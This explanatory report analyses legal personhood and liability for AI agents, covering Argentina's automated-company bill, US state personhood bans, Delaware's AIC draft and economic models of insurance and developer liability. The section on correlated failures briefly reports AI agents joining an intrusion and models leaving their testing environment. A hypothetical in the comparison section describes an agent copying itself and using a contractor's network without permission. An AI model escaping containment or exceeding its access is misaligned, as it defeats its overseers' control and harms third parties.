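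Under the draft, the founder, or "promoter", has unlimited liability for the debts of setting up and registering the DAO. Once registered, the DAO takes over those debts and the promoter is free of them. The subheading of Stanciuc's article, that the bill "still needs a human on the hook for its debts", is therefore true only before registration. Someone who lost money to the DAO's code a year later could claim against the DAO, but not against the promoter for having founded it.

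This would help people like Andrew Samuels, who did not know whom to notify when he sued Lido DAO, by giving them a registered address and a named representative to contact. In exchange, the members would be protected from the DAO's debts, whereas the judge in Lido's case held that large investors could be liable as partners. Article 264 also bars regulators from inspecting parts of the code that are trade secrets without a court order, which could delay an explanation of what went wrong.

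*Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house of Congress, is stricter than the government's draft. The table compares the two.

| | Automated company, government draft | DAO, government draft | Automated company, lower-house bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human post that the AI provisions require | None | Legal representative | Compliance officer living in Argentina |
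| Who pays for harm | The company | The DAO | The company, and in some cases its managers and members |
| Insurance | Not required | Not required | Required above a certain size or level of risk |
| Records | No special rule | Must allow others to reconstruct its finances | Must allow audits of important automated decisions |

Under the lower-house bill, the compliance officer is responsible for the automated system operating lawfully. If the post stays empty for more than 30 days, the managers, and any members who tolerated the vacancy, become personally liable for debts that arise while it is empty. The penalty is clever because it removes limited liability from the people best placed to fill the post, but it does not stop them from appointing someone who has no money and does not understand the software. The insurance requirement would do more for victims, although the bill leaves the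 threshold to later regulations.

### What the Senate has done with the bill

A Senate committee began work on the government's bill in June, when the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, and two other officials presented it (Senado de la Nación, *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*). *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) quotes him as seeing no reason to think these companies would be less safe. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) lists the objections, which concerned liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs.

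The committee heard from twelve more speakers on 11 August. Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General* reports that Ricardo Nissen, a company lawyer, agreed that the 1972 law needed changing but said the bill would only let business owners escape liability. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, replied that founders were leaving Argentina for places such as Delaware, whose laws suited modern business better. The head of the country's financial intelligence unit said the bill would strengthen controls on money laundering.

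Nissen was criticising the whole bill, and limited liability is not new in Argentina. His criticism is strongest against the automated company, which Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen por el proyecto* (2026) describes as one of the most disputed parts of the bill. Heredia Querro's argument is a good reason for faster registration and digital shares, but founders could have both without companies that nobody is responsible for supervising.

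The government backed down the following week. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026), companies run by AI will have to name a responsible person. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced the change in committee. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) quotes her as wanting human beings to be responsible, but reports that the responsible person could be a juridical person with the skill to control the automated systems.

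A human being held responsible for the software would have a personal reason to supervise it, as John Park of Acme Markets had with his warehouse. If a company could fill the role, a founder could appoint a second company with few assets, and that company might be automated too. Senators could prevent this by requiring a human being at the end of the chain, as the lower-house bill does, or by requiring the responsible company to carry insurance.

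In late August the government was still negotiating changes to the companies bill to win votes, according to Beraza's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (2026). Milei has since called Congress into extraordinary session for December. Perfil's *Milei convocó a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026) lists four bills on the agenda, including the 2027 budget, but not the companies bill. In an extraordinary session Congress can consider only what the president puts on the agenda, so the Senate cannot vote on the companies bill this month unless he adds it.

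## Laws that forbid legal personhood for AI

Several American states have passed laws to keep software from becoming a legal person, while Argentina's Senate is considering companies run by software. Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, count 12 states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022 and four that have enacted them.

Idaho passed the first of these laws before the release of ChatGPT, and AI was a small part of it. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, was reacting mainly to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature. According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), she warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

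| State | Enacted | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | April 2023 | A general definition of "person" for reading the state's statutes |
| Utah | 2024 | No governmental entity may grant legal personhood to AI, animals or the environment, or recognise it in them |
| Tennessee | April 2026 | "Person" in the state's code does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine |

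Only Idaho and Utah have outright bans. North Dakota's bill originally prohibited personhood for both AI and corporations, but legislators replaced the prohibition with a definition. Tennessee's Senate also cut its bill down, with an amendment that removed definitions of "life" and "natural person", according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The Senate then passed the bill 26 to 6 and the House passed it 93 to 2, and it became law as Public Chapter 781 on 28 April, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

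A definition of "person" governs how courts read statutes that use the word. Unlike Utah's ban, it does not expressly stop a judge from recognising an AI system as a person under judge-made law. This difference has had no practical effect so far, because no American court has tried to recognise one that way.

Oklahoma nearly joined these states. Its House passed House Bill 3546 by 94 votes to 2 on 23 March 2026, and a Senate committee approved it on 16 April. PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) lists the last action as 21 April, when the bill was added to those awaiting a full Senate vote. The bill went no further, and its sponsor, Cody Maynard, has said he may bring back some of his ideas in a new version, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

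In Missouri, House committees had approved two bills to forbid AI personhood by early March, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Legislators have also introduced bills in Wisconsin, Washington and South Carolina. Ohio's House Bill 469 was still in a House committee in late November, according to the Ohio General Assembly's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. The bill will lapse at the end of the year unless both houses pass it.

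These laws and bills can deny AI systems legal personhood, declare that the systems are not conscious, and make humans or companies liable for the harm the systems cause. A legislature can do any one of these without the others. The four enacted laws deal only with personhood. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin also declare AI systems non-sentient and incapable of bearing responsibility for harm.

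### Ohio's House Bill 469

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would do all three. Its first section, 1357.01, defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, including through "rules-based logic", a definition broad enough to cover a chess program. An "owner" is anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates the system, so in the office-supplies example both the firm and the developer would be owners of the agent.

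Section 1357.02 declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and denies them any form of legal personhood. Section 1357.03 makes any marriage to an AI system void. The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, is mainly concerned about the powers that spouses often hold, such as making medical or financial decisions for each other.

Under section 1357.04, an AI system cannot be an officer, director or manager of a company, and any such appointment is void. Section 1357.05 bars it from owning property. Anything it earns belongs to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". Those may be different people, so if the office-supplies agent made $50,000 by reselling paper, the firm and the developer could both claim the money. The section would at least make it harder for them to keep the money from the stranger by saying that it belonged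 to the agent.

Section 1357.06 makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any harm from an AI system. Read literally, this is strict liability, so the stranger could recover the cost of the servers from the firm without proving carelessness. But under section 1357.07, an owner's failure to supervise a system may count as negligence, which would hardly matter if owners were liable regardless of negligence.

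The bill is also unclear about developers. Section 1357.06 makes them liable for defects but not for a customer's misuse, unless the claimant proves negligence or a design defect. Yet a developer is also an owner, because it created the system. The blog post *Ohio House Bill 469* raises another problem. If a chatbot user comes to harm, the user might be the person who "directed" the chatbot, and a company could argue that the victim was responsible.

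Section 1357.08 voids any attempt to hold an AI system itself liable. Under sections 1357.09 and 1357.10, developers and owners must give priority to safety and cannot escape liability just by labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained". Under section 1357.12, they must promptly report incidents that cause death, serious injury or major property damage, and cooperate with investigators. This could help victims get an explanation, though the bill sets no penalty for failing to report.

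Section 1357.11 deals with companies that have too little money. Suppose the developer runs the agent through a subsidiary with $20,000. To make the developer pay for a breach of the bill's rules by piercing the veil, the stranger would have to show one of three things:

- The developer deliberately kept the subsidiary short of money to avoid paying damages.
- It used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability.
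- It directly controlled the AI system or decisions about its risks, while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

The last of these would fit a developer that controls the agent's updates, but the stranger would still have to prove that the developer was trying to shield itself. The section also doesn't specify that proving one of the three is enough, so claimants might also have to satisfy Ohio's ordinary test for veil piercing.

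### Keeping responsibility with people

Claggett says he wants "the human to be liable for any misconduct". Maynard told SAN that Oklahoma needed to act early so companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". He also said in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026) that AI should "not replace human responsibility".

The concern behind these laws is the one Chesterman raises, that manufacturers would tell victims to sue a machine with no money. A ban rules this out in advance.

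Pope Leo XIV made a similar argument in a speech to AI scientists and other experts at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave the people they harm facing "a faceless entity", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*.

The official text, Leo XIV's *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), also gives a different reason, that AI systems have no body and feel neither joy nor pain. Companies have no body or feelings either, yet they are legal persons, so this does not explain why AI systems should not be. The point about responsibility is stronger. A company can be faceless too, but it normally has officers whom a court can question or jail. Later in the speech, Leo called for clear accountability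 and appropriate remedies for any harm, which a ban on AI personhood does not provide by itself.

AI systems are already not legal persons, which weakens the case for a ban. Air Canada lost when it tried to deny liability for its chatbot, even though British Columbia had no such ban. California's AB 316 addresses that defense more directly than a ban does, by barring defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

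A ban could still be useful as a precaution. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) expects pressure for some form of AI personhood because law develops by analogy, and companies already have legal rights. Courts could extend those rights to AI systems case by case, without anyone deciding who would pay for the harm those systems cause. A ban would leave that decision to the legislature. Developers could still lobby for personhood without adequate insurance, but they would have to do so openly and persuade legislators to change the law.

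Some sponsors also want to protect children. The Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites teenagers who died by suicide after forming attachments to chatbots. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post summarising a survey of the bills, considers this reason particularly weak. That assessment is right, because excluding chatbots from the state code's definition of "person" will not make them less appealing to a lonely teenager.

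### Declaring AI non-conscious

Claggett has said that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient", and cites the religious doctrine that only humans bear God's image. Scientists and philosophers disagree. Tony Rost, in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but objects to laws that also settle the question for every future system.

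Ohio's bill forbids treating any AI system as conscious, whatever evidence emerges. That goes further than denying AI systems legal protection for now, which would be similar to setting the voting age at 18. Legislatures often draw firm lines where the facts are uncertain, and a state can set a voting age without claiming that everyone matures at that age.

Rost notes that companies could invoke an AI system's moral status to resist regulation, for example by refusing to delete a dangerous model on the grounds that deletion would harm it. The declaration's one practical use might be to remove that excuse, but a statute could also do so by letting regulators order a shutdown whether or not the system is conscious. Ohio could drop the declaration without weakening the bill's liability rules.

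### Changing a ban later

None of the laws and bills Rost reviewed expires after a set period or provides for scientific review. Alexander and Caviola fear that states will lock in decisions they later regret. A simple reply is that these are ordinary statutes, which legislators could repeal by majority vote if AI systems turned out to be conscious or if personhood turned out to help victims.

Laws that forbid AI personhood can be repealed, but repeal depends on someone wanting it enough to campaign for it. Developers would have the money and motive to lobby for a form of personhood that limited their own liability. A change that protected AI systems from mistreatment might have no comparable backers, since the systems cannot vote.

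Rost suggests that Oklahoma's bill could have made the ban expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it. They would then have to reconsider the question, but if they failed to act, the ban would end even if nothing had changed. His other suggestion is better. A major scientific assessment, for instance by the National Academies, would trigger a mandatory review, and the ban would stay in force during the review.

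Courts could also overturn a ban. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June, according to Rost. When the group sought the release of elephants in New York, Colorado and Hawaii, judges told it that such a change in the law was up to the legislature. Liebman argues that the debates in Idaho and Utah relied on misinformation, and that judges should therefore stop leaving questions of personhood to legislators. Poor debate gives judges reason to doubt that legislators have studied the question, but judges still have to apply a valid statute.

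### A ban pays nobody

Idaho's 2022 ban on legal personhood for AI does not determine who must pay when an AI causes harm. The stranger whose servers the agent wiped would have the same claims there as before the ban, and would still have to prove fault or find a rule that does not require it. If the firm and the developer had both been careful, the stranger might receive no compensation.

Alexander and Caviola go further and suggest that a ban could make it harder to hold anyone liable for an advanced agent's actions. They argue that a court could give such an agent a reason to obey the law by taking its money or cutting off its access to computing power. Being able to sue the agent would matter most when it has its own money and no traceable owner. The office-supplies agent owns nothing, so the stranger is no worse off if it can't be sued.

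The post *Ohio House Bill 469* describes a hypothetical agent whose creator has died. The agent holds several million dollars in bitcoin and would pay for the harm it caused if a court ordered it to. Under the bill, the court could not hold the agent liable, and the post concludes that the victim would have no recourse. That seems too pessimistic, because Section 1357.05 would attribute the bitcoin to whoever was responsible for the agent, so the victim could claim against the dead creator's estate. The bill also would not stop the agent from paying voluntarily. If the agent refused and only it had the password, making it a legal person would not give the court access to the bitcoin.

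### Companies run by AI

Idaho's law preserves the personhood of corporations and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022, and Utah's law also leaves the personhood of companies intact. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* calls this inconsistent, because sponsors defended the laws by saying that only human beings are persons. Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's law, told legislators that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". The inconsistency is more in that explanation than in the laws, because a legislature can reasonably decide that personhood is useful for companies but would not be for AI systems.

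But the exception leaves a large gap, because a founder could still use Shawn Bayern's method to put a program in charge of a limited liability company. The company would be the legal person, not the program. Alexander and Caviola point out that the enacted laws do not address whether non-persons can run companies. The legal scholar Linda Halsey, whose work Liebman cites, argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of such companies. However, the statute's wording seems to let these companies remain legal persons, since it denies personhood to the program and not to the company.

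The Tennessee law's sponsors mentioned companies that had appointed AI chief executives, but the law does not mention company management. It may affect such appointments where another statute requires an officer to be a "person". Even then, a company could appoint a human who approved everything the software recommended.

Ohio's bill would go further by barring AI systems from management posts (section 1357.04). The ban might not apply to companies formed outside Ohio, since American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. It could also hurt people who deal with an AI-run company in good faith, because if the AI manager's appointment was void, the company might argue that it was not bound by contracts the manager had made.

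The section would not clearly apply to a human manager who just follows the software either. Argentina's government has agreed that companies run by AI must name someone responsible for them. An American state could require such companies to name a human with a duty to supervise the software, and punish that person for neglecting the duty. This would cover a manager who approves everything without reading it, whether or not the state also banned AI personhood.

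## What legal status would change: corporations, animals and AI compared

Proposals for electronic persons draw on two arguments for legal status. The first, made for companies, is that legal status is useful to people. The second, made for elephants and chimpanzees, is that it protects the holder's own interests.

| | Corporations | Animals | Proposed electronic persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for status | Usefulness to people | The animal's own interests or autonomy | Mostly usefulness, sometimes the system's own interests |
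| Rights sought | Owning property, making contracts, suing | Bodily liberty, protection from cruelty | Owning property, making contracts, suing |
| Duties borne | Obeying the law, paying debts, damages and fines | None | Paying for harm, in most proposals |
| Who acts for them | Directors, officers and employees | A guardian or campaign group | The system itself, or a human representative |
| Who pays for harm | The company, up to the value of its assets | The keeper | The system up to the value of its assets, or an owner, insurer or fund |
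| Who gains from recognition | Owners, managers and trading partners | The animal | Developers and owners, victims if there is enough money, and possibly the system |

The comparison with companies works for property and contracts, since a company can own a warehouse without having a mind. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* found that state legislators who denied personhood to AI had used genetics as their criterion, which they took from laws on embryos. Companies would not meet that criterion either.

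AI agents are harder to identify than companies. A company has one entry in a public register, so a creditor knows whom to sue. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical householder who lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built by other companies. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one approved the connection. A legislature that wanted to make an AI agent a legal person would first have to decide which of these agents it meant.

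Animals are the better comparison for welfare. If scientists found that an AI system could suffer, a legislature could protect it from mistreatment without giving it any duties, as it can for a dog. But recognising an animal's legal rights does not release anyone from paying for the harm it causes. If a court had sent Happy the elephant to a sanctuary, the sanctuary would still have had to compensate any visitor she injured. By contrast, a law that made an AI agent liable for its own acts might release the agent's owner from liability.

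Legal personhood also differs in whom it benefits. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* mentions chimpanzees and rivers alongside married women, who could not own property in the Netherlands until 1956. Those women gained control of their own money, but when a company becomes a legal person, it is mostly the owners who benefit. *Tool or Colleague?*, which argues against AI personhood, attributes to the legal scholar Christopher Stone the view that legal personhood is a construction that serves particular people and values.

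Delaware is considering a trial of companies run by AI agents. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* reports that the official who would run the trial and the founder of the firm building it co-wrote the public case for it. Their interest in the plan is a reason to check who would bear the losses, though it doesn't make the plan a bad one.

### An inspection that isn't worth paying for

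Suppose Dana has $5 million and puts $100,000 of it into a company that sells batteries to other businesses. An AI agent runs the company. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that its batteries will catch fire and do $10 million of damage to neighbouring buildings. An annual inspection costing $20,000 would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. The neighbours' expected loss would fall from $100,000 a year to $50,000, so the inspection would save more than it costs.

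The inspection isn't worth it to Dana, because limited liability caps her loss at the $100,000 she put in. The table shows how an owner's savings from the inspection depend on how much the owner can lose, assuming the owner is liable even without fault.

| Most the owner can lose | Expected loss without inspection | Expected loss with inspection | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
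| $4 million | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Dana would be paying $20,000 to save $500. An owner breaks even only with $4 million at stake.

A person or company with too few assets to pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such parties take too little care and engage in too many risky activities. Dana's expected liability is only $1,000 a year. If her business earns $30,000 a year before paying for any inspection, she will keep running it, although the inspection and the remaining fire risk together would cost $70,000.

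The problem is smaller if Dana has to pay only when she has been careless. The inspection would then free her from liability altogether, and the break-even stake would fall to $2 million, which is still 20 times what she can lose.

Shavell's model considers only money. Dana may also care about her neighbours or her reputation, and she may fear prison if she ignores a serious fire risk. An AI agent that owned the business in her place might have none of these reasons to pay for the inspection. If it cared only about its money and had $100,000, it would skip the inspection for the same reason as Dana does in the model. Making the agent a legal person would improve its incentives only if that also gave it more to lose.

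### One firm split into forty

Now suppose a larger firm has $4 million and keeps its batteries in 40 warehouses. The chance of a $10 million fire at one of them is 1 per cent a year. Inspecting them all would cost $20,000 in total and halve that chance. The firm has just enough at stake to make the inspections worthwhile.

The owner then puts each warehouse into a separate company with $100,000. The 40 companies still hold $4 million between them, but after a fire the neighbours can claim against only one of them. The inspections still cost $20,000 but now save the owner only $500.

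Owners can split a business among many ordinary companies, as William Carlton did with his taxis in New York. But each company needs its own registration and accounts, and usually someone to look after them. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when owners would still take enough care. He argues that because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, owners could split a business among so many of them that a capital requirement for each entity would become ineffective.

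Splitting a business into smaller companies defeats a capital requirement if the required capital shrinks with the size of the business. If instead every entity that could cause a $10 million fire had to hold $4 million, the 40 warehouse companies would need $160 million, and splitting would no longer pay. But a small business with a single warehouse would also need $4 million.

### A thousand copies of one model

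Insurance normally works because accidents happen to different people at different times. Suppose 1,000 battery companies each have a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million fire every year. If the fires are independent, an insurer can expect about ten fires a year, costing $100 million. With $200 million available each year, it would run short less than once in 500 years.

Now suppose the same AI model runs all 1,000 companies, and the only danger is a flaw that would make every copy switch off the cooling on the same night. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that this happens, in which case all 1,000 warehouses burn and the damage is $10 billion. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer with $200 million could pay only 2 per cent of each claim.

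Real failures will fall somewhere between these extremes, because customers give the same model different tools and instructions. Some evidence suggests that one company's models can fail repeatedly in similar ways. Many of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and a letter from Representative Casar's office to the Speaker of the House describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models left their testing environment. All of these happened during the developers' own tests, so they don't show how often failures would coincide across customers.

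Capital rules for insurers may not help. A common standard requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive 99.5 per cent of years, or all but one in 200. If the cooling flaw were likely to appear once in 250 years, an insurer could meet the standard while holding nothing extra for it. Making the flaw less likely would then not lower the insurer's capital requirement. Zucca therefore wants regulators to judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency.

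### Minimum capital and compulsory insurance

The simplest remedy for Dana's company is to require it to hold $4 million. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), the ideal requirement is always lower than the harm itself. Requiring the full $10 million would exclude some owners whose businesses are worth having and who would take nearly as much care with slightly less at stake.

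Even a $4 million requirement would exclude an owner who lacks that much capital but could easily afford the inspection and $50,000 a year for the remaining risk. Shavell therefore called such requirements undiscriminating. They also leave victims short, because $4 million covers less than half the damage from the fire.

Compulsory insurance requires less money at the start. A policy covering the whole $10 million would cost about $100,000 a year without the inspection and $50,000 with it, excluding the insurer's own costs. Dana would pay $20,000 for the inspection to save $50,000 on the premium. She wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because nearly all of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on her neighbours. Her business should close if it could not earn the $70,000 a year needed for the inspection and premium.

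This works only if the insurer can tell whether Dana has paid for the inspection. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and an insured owner has no financial reason to take care. Shavell found that compulsory insurance can then be worse than a capital requirement. An insurer can ask for a fire inspector's report, but would struggle to assess how well a developer had trained a model to handle an unusual emergency.

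Insurance also fails when many losses occur at once. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes raising money from investors through bonds modelled on catastrophe bonds. Investors in a catastrophe bond receive a high rate of interest but lose some or all of their money if a disaster, such as a hurricane, occurs. Developers with riskier AI systems would pay more interest. The bonds would spread a huge loss among more people, but they could pay out only as much as investors had put in. Investors can use a century of hurricane records to set a price, but AI systems have no comparable history.

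### Guarantees from owners

Dana has another $4.9 million outside the company. If she had to guarantee its debts, she would have $5 million at stake and would pay for the inspection. Shavell notes that extending liability this way reduces risk when the guarantor has assets and can control whoever causes the harm. Making affiliated companies liable for each other's debts would also undo the split into 40 companies, and Zucca recommends it for all entities under common control.

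The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, includes a guarantee of this kind. An AI agent would manage an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, owned by a single member. The AIC would need enough assets to cover its debts, plus a minimum amount of capital set by the Secretary of State. Section 81-402 would require the member to add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and section 81-403 would let the AIC's creditors enforce this duty.

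Read literally, these sections could make the member pay for the whole fire, because a new debt of $10 million would leave the company short of capital. But under section 81-303, being a member does not by itself make anyone liable for the company's debts. The section also protects a member from claims that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or agent, if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time of the act. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes the member as generally shielded from the company's debts. The legislature should clarify which reading it intends, because the difference could be worth millions of dollars to the neighbours.

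Dana could protect most of her money under either reading. Only a company or other organisation formed in Delaware may apply to join the trial, and the applicant becomes the AIC's member, so Dana would put a second company between herself and the AIC. The applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalised, and one AIC cannot own another, which prevents long chains of AI-run companies. Neither rule requires Dana to give a personal guarantee.

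### Making the developer pay

Dana can neither find nor repair a flaw in the model, so a guarantee from her does little about it. If the cooling flaw burns 1,000 warehouses and each company has $100,000, the companies can pay $100 million of the $10 billion, leaving $9.9 billion unpaid.

The developer might have prevented the fires. Suppose a test costing $20 million a year would cut the chance of the flaw appearing from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The test would prevent $50 million a year in expected damage, but a developer that bears none of the loss would save nothing by running it.

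Zucca compares this with securitisation, in which a lender bundles loands and sells them to investors but generally has to keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. A developer that had to bear 5 per cent of the unpaid $9.9 billion would have $495 million at stake, so the test would save it only about $2.5 million a year. The developer would need to have $4 billion at stake for the test to break even.

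Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of the loss that the model's users cannot pay, and the full harm caused by the model's defects if nobody can observe the developer's safety work. This is well over the $4 billion in the example. The share is this high because some of the tests a developer could run would prevent only slightly more harm than they cost, and a developer that bears less than the full loss will skip them.

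Developer liability is the best of these remedies for shared failures, because only the developer can repair every copy at once. But few developers could pay $10 billion, so a developer can be judgment-proof too. Zucca would therefore require developers to hold capital, which could drive out small developers.

If developers and owners had to pay in full, it would hardly matter to the neighbours whether the agent was also a legal person.

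### An agent with money and no owner

The case for legal status is strongest when no owner or developer can be found. Lopez's hypothetical agent Lucy has its own money and runs on a rented server. If Lucy causes a fire, the neighbours have nobody else to sue, and Lucy might be able to pay.

At present Lucy could keep its money only in a cryptocurrency wallet or in someone else's name, because a bank cannot open an account for something that the law does not treat as a person. If Lucy could hold an account itself, a court could order the bank to pay the neighbours. Legal status would then have brought money within a court's reach. The prospect of losing that money might also make Lucy more careful. For this to work, several conditions have to hold:

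- Lucy keeps enough money in the account, or enough insurance, to cover the harm it is likely to cause.
- The court can tell that Lucy caused the harm, and the penalty falls on whatever system is pursuing Lucy's goals.
- Lucy takes possible penalties into account when it plans.
- Lucy cannot move its money away or start again cheaply under another name.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. *How to Count AIs* illustrates the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame when either twin misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, so punishment never deters Betty. Fining one copy of an AI agent would likewise fail to deter another copy that had caused the harm and lost nothing.

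The article's solution is the "A-corp", a company run by AI agents. The company can act only by using a secure digital certificate, and any contract or payment made with the certificate counts as the company's. The agents in charge would have good reason not to give the certificate to another agent with different goals, which might spend the company's money or break the law in its name. Over time, companies that were careless with their certificates would run out of money.

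This is a plausible way to make a group of agents behave as one party, but it has two problems. An A-corp must have identifiable human owners, so Lucy would not qualify without a human owner. Agents with the same goals could also split themselves up as the warehouse owner did. They could run several A-corps, put the dangerous work in the one with the least money, and let it fail after an accident.

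Lucy also needs a reason to register, and an agent built for crime would have none. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that businesses run by AI agents will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if they have no lawful home in the United States. Some legitimate businesses may do so, but an agent that wants to avoid courts is unlikely to apply to a Delaware committee.

### One fire under four sets of rules

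Suppose the agent running the battery business skips the inspection to save money, and the stock catches fire. The neighbours lose $10 million, and nobody has bought liability insurance. Under the first three sets of rules, Dana has put $100,000 into the business through a company. Under the last, the agent owns the business and has $100,000 of its own.

| | Who owes the money | Must the neighbours prove carelessness? | What they can collect | Who could go to prison |
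|---|---|---|---|---|
| No status for AI | Dana's company | Yes | $100,000 | Dana, if she committed a crime |
| Ban with human liability | Dana's company, and possibly Dana | No | $100,000, or up to $5 million if Dana is liable too | Dana, if she committed a crime |
| AI-run company | The AIC | Yes, with help from legal presumptions | The AIC's capital, and possibly more from its member | Dana, if she committed a crime |
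| Full personhood | The agent | Yes | $100,000 | Nobody connected with the business |

**If the agent has no legal status**, it is a tool, so its decision to skip the inspection counts as the company's. The neighbours can probably prove the company was careless, because the inspection would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. They can reach Dana's personal money only if she was careless herself, for example by telling the agent to skip inspections, or if a court pierces the corporate veil and makes her liable for the company's debts.

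**A ban with human liability.** Under a law like Ohio's House Bill 469, whoever directed or employed the agent is responsible for the harm, with no need to prove fault. That makes the case easier to win, but Dana's company would have no more money to pay damages. The bill's broad definition of an owner might cover Dana too, if she controlled the agent herself. The neighbours would gain from the liability rule, and the ban on personhood would add nothing.

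**An AI-run company.** Delaware's draft would help the neighbours prove their case. Under section 81-103, a court presumes that the agent knew any fact it possessed or could derive from its training, and that it intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. The agent must also keep a signed record of everything it does, so the neighbours might find out why it skipped the inspection, but they would have to get the record through their lawsuit. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the draft exempts from freedom of information requests many of the records that companies give the state's regulators.

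How much the neighbours could collect depends on the minimum capital, which the draft leaves to the Secretary of State. If the minimum were $100,000, they might be no better off than under the first set of rules. If it were $4 million, the inspection would have been worth paying for and the fire would have been less likely. Even without a guarantee, the draft could be better for victims than Article 14 of Argentina's bill, which sets no minimum. The member would also lose its protection if it used the AIC to break the law and should have known that the conduct was illegal. This might apply if the battery store violated the fire code.

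An AIC must tell its trading partners that it is part of a temporary test and how to complain, but it does not have to tell the neighbours, so they would have had no warning. Trading partners can also refuse to deal with the AIC or demand a guarantee.

Nobody had introduced the draft in Delaware's legislature by 19 November, according to Quinn. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that on 26 October James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked the state's governor for documents about the draft.

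**Full personhood.** The neighbours can sue the agent and take its $100,000, but it has no owner who could add more. They could still sue the developer if a flaw in the model contributed to the fire, unless the law that made the agent a person also protected its developer. If the agent had $5 million of its own at stake, it would have had good reason to pay for the inspection. But if it had all the powers of a legal person, it could also do what Dana did: put $100,000 into a company, let the company store the batteries, and keep the other $4.9 million safe.
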